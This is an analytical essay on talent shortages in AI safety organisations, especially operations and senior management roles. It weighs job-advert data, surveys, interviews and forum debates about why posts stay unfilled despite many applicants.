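Later in the review, 80,000 Hours says that the two surveys identified these roles as the most important bottleneck to growth. This is a stronger claim than that they are the hardest to fill, because an organisation may find it very hard to hire a Mandarin speaker and still be able to double in size without one.

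### Adverts, applicants and training places

Job adverts provide a much larger sample. 80,000 Hours' job board listed 3,654 adverts for work in AI safety and security between March 2023 and March 2026, each tagged with the main skills required. Operations was a tag on 19.2% of them, behind research (43%), policy (24.4%) and software engineering (20.7%). Until mid-2024 the board filed strategy jobs under operations, and correcting for this lowers the figure to about 15.2%. The correction is rough because it assumes that the ratio of strategy to operations jobs stayed the same.

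Operations was much more common in leadership posts. Of 349 such adverts, 52.4% had the management tag, 35.5% the operations tag and 8.6% the research tag. (An advert can have several tags, and the 35.5% still includes some older strategy jobs.) Operations' share is high partly because any post with a word such as "chief", "head" or "director" in its title counted as leadership, which automatically included chief operating officers, chiefs of staff and directors of operations.

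The adverts show what employers wanted, but not which posts they failed to fill. A post that attracts a good hire within a month counts the same as one that stays open for a year. Many senior posts never reach a public job board.

In April 2026, Kairos and Constellation said that research posts attract dozens of qualified applicants, while other posts often attract hundreds of applications but only 0 to 5 people who meet the core requirements of strong mission alignment, meaningful context and general competence. They based this estimate on their own hiring and on anecdotes from their networks, and did not list the posts or employers.

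Even if the estimate is right, whether talent is scarce depends on how many employers want the same people. If five employers each have one vacancy and the same five suitable people apply to all of them, each employer appears to have plenty of candidates, but there is only one per vacancy.

The two organisations also estimated that about seven fellowships would train around 300 people for non-research work in 2026, while about 20 research fellowships would train 2,000 to 2,500. These numbers are roughly in proportion to the existing workforce, which they put at a few hundred people in non-research jobs and a few thousand researchers. This makes the difference in training places weaker evidence of a shortage of non-research staff.

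Kairos and Constellation's stronger evidence is that existing fellowships for people who want to help the field grow led to only an estimated five to ten such hires a year, and that most participants in the main fellowship still planned to become researchers. All these estimates appeared in the announcement of the Generator Residency, the two organisations' own programme for generalists, so both organisations had an interest in the answer.

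Evidence from an exploratory 2026 study is more mixed. Its two authors, who were trying to move into AI safety, contacted about 20 organisations and reported on seven interviews and one written response. Most conversations were with organisations working on governance or field-building. One person who matches candidates to jobs said about half of the roles they filled in a year were related to AI safety operations. But a leader at a small, established research organisation said hiring operations staff was not among its main problems, because a referral had solved its most recent difficulty.

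That leader's experience is compatible with a wider shortage, because a well-connected organisation may fill its post with someone another organisation also needed. The authors suggested that motivated junior applicants may be plentiful, and that the shortage is of senior professionals with years of experience outside the field. They acknowledged that their sample was too small to settle the matter and that their own job searches made them more likely to see a gap.

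*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches much the same conclusion, drawing on about three years of posts and documents and five interviews with senior operations professionals. It ranks operations among the hardest kinds of work to hire for. It describes heads of operations and chiefs of staff as especially scarce, but bases this on unpublished data and interviews. It also notes that outsiders may not notice a shortage of leaders, because a researcher may take over managing an organisation out of duty when nobody else can be found.

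### Other candidates for the bottleneck

MATS Research, which runs the MATS fellowship, carried out 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. It concluded that the main constraint was a lack of senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. A senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so organisations choose applicants who need little supervision, even when they have the money to hire more people.

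Most of the interviews were about technical research, so it is unsurprising that researchers came out as the main shortage. MATS Research describes the report as a synthesis of impressions, not a quantitative study. The report also found growing demand for "Amplifiers", who support research, manage projects across organisations and turn technical work into action. When a reader asked how well the predictions in MATS's 2024 report had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

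The shortages of researchers and operators overlap in research management. In 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety*, Ryan Kidd, co-executive director of MATS, called research management a substantial bottleneck. He said project managers and executive coaches can do it well without being great researchers. Such managers can keep junior researchers motivated and on schedule, but probably can't tell them which question is worth a year's work, so hiring more of them would relieve only part of the shortage that MATS found. Kidd also said the field lacked executives, and that someone who had managed and grown a team of 30 or more could make a big difference even with little direct experience of AI.

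The training organisation BlueDot spoke to more than ten hiring managers, whose main difficulty was finding people who care about AI risk and can lead work independently. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* gives four example profiles, in engineering, research, communications and policy, but none in operations. BlueDot offers the profiles only as illustrations, so the omission is weak evidence that operators are easy to find. The difficulty the managers described would apply just as well to hiring a head of operations.

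*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post from May 2026, argues that yet another group is the bottleneck. All these groups may be in short supply, but only one can be the bottleneck in the strict sense. To find out which, someone would have to ask employers how much more they could do with an extra person of each kind. 80,000 Hours asked leaders a similar question in 2017. They thought that doubling their funding would let them do 28% more good, and that doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 49% more. But 80,000 Hours did not divide the applicants by skill, and none of the recent studies of AI safety reports a comparison between skills.

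### Shared sources and missing figures

The recent sources are less independent than their number suggests. Kidd helped direct and edit the MATS study and commented on a draft of *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, which acknowledges relying heavily on what Kidd and MATS have published. The two people who wrote the exploratory study also commented on that draft. Barnes, who helped run the 2025 survey, supplied the data on job adverts. If an employer complains about hiring to a few of these people, the same complaint could easily appear in several reports.

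Most of the organisations that describe a shortage also offer a remedy for it. 80,000 Hours advises candidates and searches for them on behalf of employers, BlueDot teaches a course that it recommends to applicants who lack context, and MATS trains researchers. They talk to employers constantly, so they are well placed to notice a shortage, but they have little incentive to announce that posts have become easy to fill. 80,000 Hours did say something close to that in 2020, which is a reason to take its later warnings more seriously.

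None of these sources reports how long operations posts stay open or how often candidates turn down offers. Without such figures, it is hard to distinguish a shortage of able people from slow hiring, unattractive jobs or employers with very high standards.

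## Why do posts stay unfilled when hundreds of people apply?

*New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports that hiring managers in the field describe getting hundreds of applications for one post, yet some posts stay open for months. It follows up the exploratory study of the same year and draws on 25 interviews, 18 with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with leaders and recruiters. People in and around the field have offered six main explanations for the unfilled posts, most of which can be true at once.

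### Few applicants have everything employers want

Suppose 300 people apply to be head of operations. Of these, 20% have senior experience, 10% have context and 20% have the judgement the employer wants. If these qualities are independent, the expected number of applicants with all three is 300 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1.2, and roughly 30% of such hiring rounds would have no suitable applicant. If the employer stopped asking for context, the expected number of suitable applicants would rise to 12.

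The percentages are invented, and the qualities are probably not independent. AI safety is a young field, so people with senior experience may rarely have context. If only 3% of the senior applicants had context, there would be about one suitable applicant in every three hiring rounds. But context and judgement may often occur together, since employers partly assess judgement by how someone reasons about AI risk.

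Finding the right person is also hard. If the early stages let through 90% of suitable applicants and 5% of the rest, about 16 people get through and only one of them is suitable. The employer then has good reason to add further tests.

*Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* (gergo, 2025) makes the fullest case for this explanation. It describes a highly skilled professional who applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy, was rejected in the first round, and couldn't see why. Soon afterwards they went to an Effective Altruism Global conference and told gergo, "Oh, I get it now." The context described in the post includes what the various organisations do, more than twenty concepts, many books, and the views of the field's best-known supporters and opponents. Someone could run a large organisation very well without having come across most of this.

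However, gergo lists operations among the kinds of work that need less context, and middle and upper management among those that need more. The explanation therefore fits chief operating officers and chiefs of staff better than finance or office staff. It is also consistent with Kairos and Constellation's estimate that a non-research post attracts at most five people who meet the core requirements. One hiring manager in the follow-up study was more positive and routinely saw at least 20 candidates per round who seemed ready to advance, though that is a lower standard than being ready for the job.

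### Can an outsider learn the context in weeks?

If experienced managers can pick up context quickly, employers could hire them and teach them afterwards. Several people interviewed for the exploratory 2026 study thought that, for most generalist posts, a competent senior professional could gain a working knowledge of AI safety in weeks, whereas professional judgement and outside relationships take years to develop. One organisation had hired a senior professional with no AI safety experience, who reportedly learned enough within weeks and then made the organisation much more effective.

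A commenter who had run a small AI safety group doubted that people could learn so fast without a great deal of individual mentoring, which the commenter didn't think anyone provided. People who claimed otherwise, the commenter thought, probably had low standards. The commenter also warned that someone can reduce the field's competing worldviews to a few bullet points and wrongly believe they understand them. An accountant may be happy to stay in that role, but an employer that hires a manager without much grasp of strategy may have to limit how far it promotes them.

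The successful hire is only one case, and the job was in institutional engagement, where outside experience and contacts are unusually valuable. The two sides may also have had different standards in mind. After a few weeks, someone might be able to run a hiring round well but not to decide which research programme to close. Interviewees in the exploratory study disagreed in this way about research managers. One thought a strong project manager without a research background would struggle, while another thought seniority mattered more.

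Some employers ask for less than gergo's long list. David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety and governance group, commented on gergo's post that he needed candidates to care about impact, take AI risk seriously and have thought about how soon advanced AI might arrive, but they didn't need to know the field's jargon, people or events. A candidate could understand the idea of a fast AI takeoff, for instance, without knowing the phrase "takeoff speed". An employer that tests for ideas rather than vocabulary would keep more of the 12 people in the example above.

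### Unattractive jobs and poor screening

Posts may also stay unfilled because suitable people are put off by the jobs or fail badly designed tests. An anonymous manager with about nine years' experience argued this on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2022. Organisations had approached the manager about senior operations posts many times in a few months, but many of the jobs looked unappealing. In some adverts, setting up routine processes made up more than half the work. Others presented the job as freeing existing leaders to do strategy, which sounded to the manager like doing whatever the leaders disliked. One hiring manager more or less said that someone without a technical background would have no part in the biggest strategic decisions.

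The manager also thought employers gave too much weight to belonging to the effective altruism movement. The manager had heard that some employers treated even a committed effective altruist as the "wildcard" in a final round if that person had never worked for one of the movement's organisations.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was involved in hiring for senior operations posts and disagreed with much of this. He had never seen a job as badly designed as those in the post, though he found it easy to believe such jobs existed. But he said some candidates were unreasonably opposed to ever doing repetitive work, even when it was important. He had spoken to about 60 people when choosing participants for a training programme. He also suspected that some employers were deliberately promising little so that new hires wouldn't expect more influence than they would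 get.

Their main disagreement was about strategy. Shlegeris said that people without context often have strong opinions that make little sense given an organisation's aims. His examples were whether to hire junior or senior researchers, whom the research is for, and whether to encourage weekend work. The anonymous manager replied that many workplaces face such questions, and that someone who had seen several workplaces would have better instincts about weekend work. Another commenter pointed out that the decision requires both experience, to predict what weekend work will do to a team, and context, to judge whether the goal justifies it. One person need not have both if colleagues respect each other's expertise. That seems right, and it weakens the case for demanding everything from a single hire.

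An employee of Rethink Priorities said that the organisation's senior operations hiring had mostly gone more smoothly than the employee had expected. This suggested that people reporting a severe shortage had other jobs in mind.

Complaints about screening have continued. In interviews for the 2026 follow-up, one senior professional described an eight-stage process that lasted eight months, for a job managing a small team. It included a work trial and two work tests totalling eight hours. In another account, the work test covered different skills from those the job description centred on. Five interviewees said employers had combined several unrelated functions into one job.

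These accounts are one-sided, because rejected candidates often don't learn the reason. Employers also have reason to be cautious. At one organisation, candidates with impressive operations CVs were "surprisingly underperformant" in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background excelled. This is a good argument for work trials, but it also suggests that employers who screen first by CV are probably rejecting some of their best candidates.

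Some of the career changers told the interviewers that employers would rather leave a post empty than risk hiring the wrong person. Whether this is wise depends on how easily the employer can dismiss a bad hire. Suppose a good head of operations adds one staff-year of output annually and a bad one reduces output by the same amount. The employer can hire someone now with a 70% chance of being good, or search for six months and find someone with a 90% chance. Over two years, if the employer never dismisses anyone, hiring now yields 0.8 staff-years on average and waiting yields 1.2. If it dismisses a bad hire after six months and leaves the post empty, hiring now yields 1.25 and waiting yields 1.3, so the search gains almost nothing. With the same dismissal policy, a year-long search would yield only 0.85.

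According to gergo, employers are very reluctant to dismiss people, partly because funders may take a dismissal as a warning sign about management. If so, funders could shorten some vacancies by being more tolerant of hires that don't work out.

### Pay and location

An employer that can't fill a job at £60,000 but could at £90,000 can end its shortage by paying more. If a shortage persists when pay rises, too few people can do the work, and more money won't quickly produce them. One employer may still fill its post by outbidding another, but the other employer is then left with a vacancy.

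The two can be hard to tell apart in AI safety, because the effect of higher pay depends on whether the employer requires context. Suppose higher pay attracts 60 more senior applicants to the job in the earlier example, none of whom knows anything about AI safety. They add 12 people to the qualified pool if the employer doesn't require context, and nobody if it does.

The clearest evidence of a shortage at the current wage is old and comes from universities. In its article on operations, 80,000 Hours said universities often fixed salaries too low to attract the most talented operations staff. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk explained that an academic project manager needs roughly the same skills as one in business, where pay can be better.

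Location may matter too. The recruiter who reported in 2022 that hiring was easy had worked for two fully remote organisations. The recruiter argued that San Francisco and London were very expensive and operations jobs there offered relatively low pay and status, so a student willing to move to either city would do better to pursue technical work. Remote employers could recruit anywhere, and their salaries went further in cheaper places. Most of the organisations that others in the discussion described as struggling seemed to be hiring only in the San Francisco Bay Area. But the recruiter's current employer also worked on many causes, which widened its pool of applicants, so it's unclear from this comparison how much remote work contributed.

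Pay may also not be the main obstacle to hiring senior staff. *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA*, a forum post responding to 80,000 Hours' latest claims of a shortage, argues that many managers late in their careers might take a high-impact job for a nominal salary. The writer bases this on knowing good managers, not on job offers they accepted. Raising pay would also meet resistance within effective altruism. Ula Zarosa, who has worked for several of the movement's charities, argued in a forum discussion that directors should not earn much more than their colleagues.

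### Is "operations" one skill?

Some people reject the idea of an operations shortage because they think "operations" covers too many kinds of work. One forum commenter had seen the word applied to sets of skills that barely overlapped. The commenter said the tasks often required great skill, but the jobs offered little autonomy and comparatively little pay. The commenter agreed that many organisations needed particular people, but saw no general operations skill that they all lacked. Without a shared gap, it would be hard to design one training programme for all of them.

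Another forum post pointed out that in business, operations usually means producing and delivering an organisation's goods or services. An operations manager at a factory or health clinic looks for the slowest stage and improves it. But effective altruism organisations had advertised for "operations managers" to handle someone else's email and diary. One reader replied that such adverts had led them to rule out operations as a career for now, even though they loved improving processes. Someone else defended the broad usage, arguing that an organisation of two to six people can't separate the two jobs.

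Job titles confuse applicants even when an advert avoids the word "operations". Mark Aiken, commenting on *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, said he had seen some chief of staff jobs that were strategic and others that were essentially administrative. He would apply for a human resources manager job if the advert said the organisation was recruiting rapidly, but not if it also mentioned setting pay and complying with employment law in several countries, because he would know he lacked the expertise. More precise adverts would save applicants and employers time, but they wouldn't increase the number of specialists.

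The objection is a good reason to distrust any single figure for the supply of "operations talent", but it doesn't rule out shortages in some roles. The recruiter who had found hiring easy in 2022 accepted that founders and executives were hard to find, but thought it odd to call their work "operations".

### Can organisations absorb more people?

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (February 2026), Nick asked why problems that supposedly needed more workers had so few jobs. Every new post on 80,000 Hours' job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, some with elite credentials. Nick wondered why organisations didn't hire more of these people if they had money and the next five to ten years were vital.

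Conor Barnes, who manages the job board, said that applicants with great credentials often lacked the context or particular skills a job required. He also said that even if a problem needed more people, the organisations working on it might not have enough management capacity to take them on. Barnes thought Nick was underestimating how difficult it is to coordinate a growing staff. He added that competition is especially fierce for jobs at effective altruism organisations, and that many useful jobs exist elsewhere.

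Nick answered that an employer with 300 good applicants can choose whoever needs the least supervision. He said that technology companies expanded quickly during the pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit, as employers do when they urgently need staff. If AI safety organisations lack the capacity to manage newcomers, he argued, funders should pay for middle managers, induction and training.

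Nick's point about selectivity explains why a well-qualified applicant might be rejected, but not why a post would stay empty. The comparison with technology companies is also weaker than it looks, because many of them made large layoffs in 2022 and 2023, and a company with tens of thousands of staff can survive a poor hire more easily than a charity with ten. But the proposal to fund management does follow from Barnes's argument.

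Other commenters were more concerned about honesty. Ebenezer Dukakis imagined a restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The advert may be accurate about the tacos, but people who crossed town for nothing will still be annoyed. He thought recruiters could keep advertising but should tell people what to expect. A career changer with small children and a demanding job wrote that they would like to know if recent graduates of elite colleges could fill all the posts. These complaints are fair, because someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know their chances of being hired, and they can't work that out from a statement that a problem needs more people.

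Limited capacity is partly a shortage of managers. If each manager can supervise six people, an organisation that can't find one more manager may have to turn away six good junior applicants. A surplus of junior candidates and a shortage of senior ones would then have the same cause. But capacity could also be limited because the founders have no time to bring in a new manager, or because the organisation has no further project worth the money. Similarly, Zarosa said in the discussion that a charity must remain cost-effective as it grows and can't hire people just to give them jobs.

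Limited capacity to absorb new staff explains why organisations advertise few posts better than it explains why advertised posts stay empty. An organisation that couldn't absorb anyone would have little reason to advertise, unless it was looking for a manager who would make further hiring possible.

### Hiring through personal contacts

Many jobs are never publicly advertised. gergo guessed that 30–50% of paid roles in the movement are filled without a traditional open hiring round, for example through referrals or volunteer work that becomes a job. Barnes agreed but thought the share depended heavily on seniority, and estimated it at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones. Both estimates are impressions, though Barnes's work gives him a wide view of the job market.

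Employers have practical reasons to hire this way. An open round takes a lot of staff time, and in a small field hiring managers often think they already know most of the suitable people. A disappointed job-seeker defended the practice in the forum post *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, saying they would exhaust their own professional network before starting a full hiring round. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists in 2026, argued that an advert for a "highly skilled generalist" mostly tests applicants' self-confidence, while a trusted contact can apply the employer's intended standard. But he acknowledged that relying on contacts meant not hiring from outside his circle. Aiken compared the result to musical chairs, with the same people moving between the same organisations.

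Experienced managers from other fields usually change jobs because a headhunter or acquaintance approaches them, according to *Why it's so hard to get experienced senior managers for EA*. They don't compete with 200 other applicants, and they have little time to read the field's literature before anyone has shown interest in them. If this is right, the hundreds of people who answer a public advert may include few of the managers employers want, while private referrals mostly reach people already in the field.

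In *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, Emily Marais, a freelance web designer and developer, describes trying to enter the field from outside. She decided to make the move in late 2025. In two calls, career advisers told her that the field needed her skills, although she rarely saw them requested on job boards. She then volunteered for two organisations, redesigning a page for one and rebuilding the other's website. She also took a course and attended a conference in London. After six months of treating her paid work like a side project, she had promising leads but no contract. She worried that most people wouldn't persist for that long.

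A web designer's difficulties show how the lack of a recognised route in harms people trying to enter the field, especially those without savings, though they are weak evidence about the market for chief operating officers. Seven of the career changers interviewed for the follow-up study had come to feel that continuing was unsustainable. One interviewee suggested learning from the former Presidential Management Fellowship, which gave American graduates a single assessment that every federal agency recognised, followed by two years of paid work. AI safety has no single employer to place people, but several organisations could agree to accept the same assessment. Aiken proposed short paid projects, such as asking an outsider to improve a recruitment process, which would give the employer something useful even if neither side wanted to continue.

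### Which explanations fit together

| Explanation | Remedy it implies |
|---|---|
| Few people combine all the qualities | Teach context to experienced managers, or give managers' experience to people with context |
| Jobs and tests are badly designed | Offer senior hires real authority, and test for the work itself |
| Pay or location deters people | Raise salaries or allow remote work |
| "Operations" covers unrelated skills | Advertise and train for specific functions |
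| Organisations can't absorb more staff | Fund managers and induction before wider hiring |
| Hiring runs on personal contacts | Search outside the field, and create a recognised way in |

Most of these explanations reinforce one another. Employers demand context that few people have, and the shortage of suitable candidates encourages them to rely on referrals. Outsiders then have fewer chances to gain that context, so the next employer finds them just as unprepared. An organisation that can't find a manager also has nobody to train the junior staff who might become managers later.

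Shlegeris and the anonymous manager mainly disagree about how much context a senior operator needs. If Shlegeris is right, lowering the requirement would fill posts with people whom leaders would often have to overrule, and it would be better to train people before giving them authority. If the anonymous manager is right, employers are causing much of the shortage themselves and could ease it in their next hiring round. A finance director may well need a different amount of context from a chief of staff.
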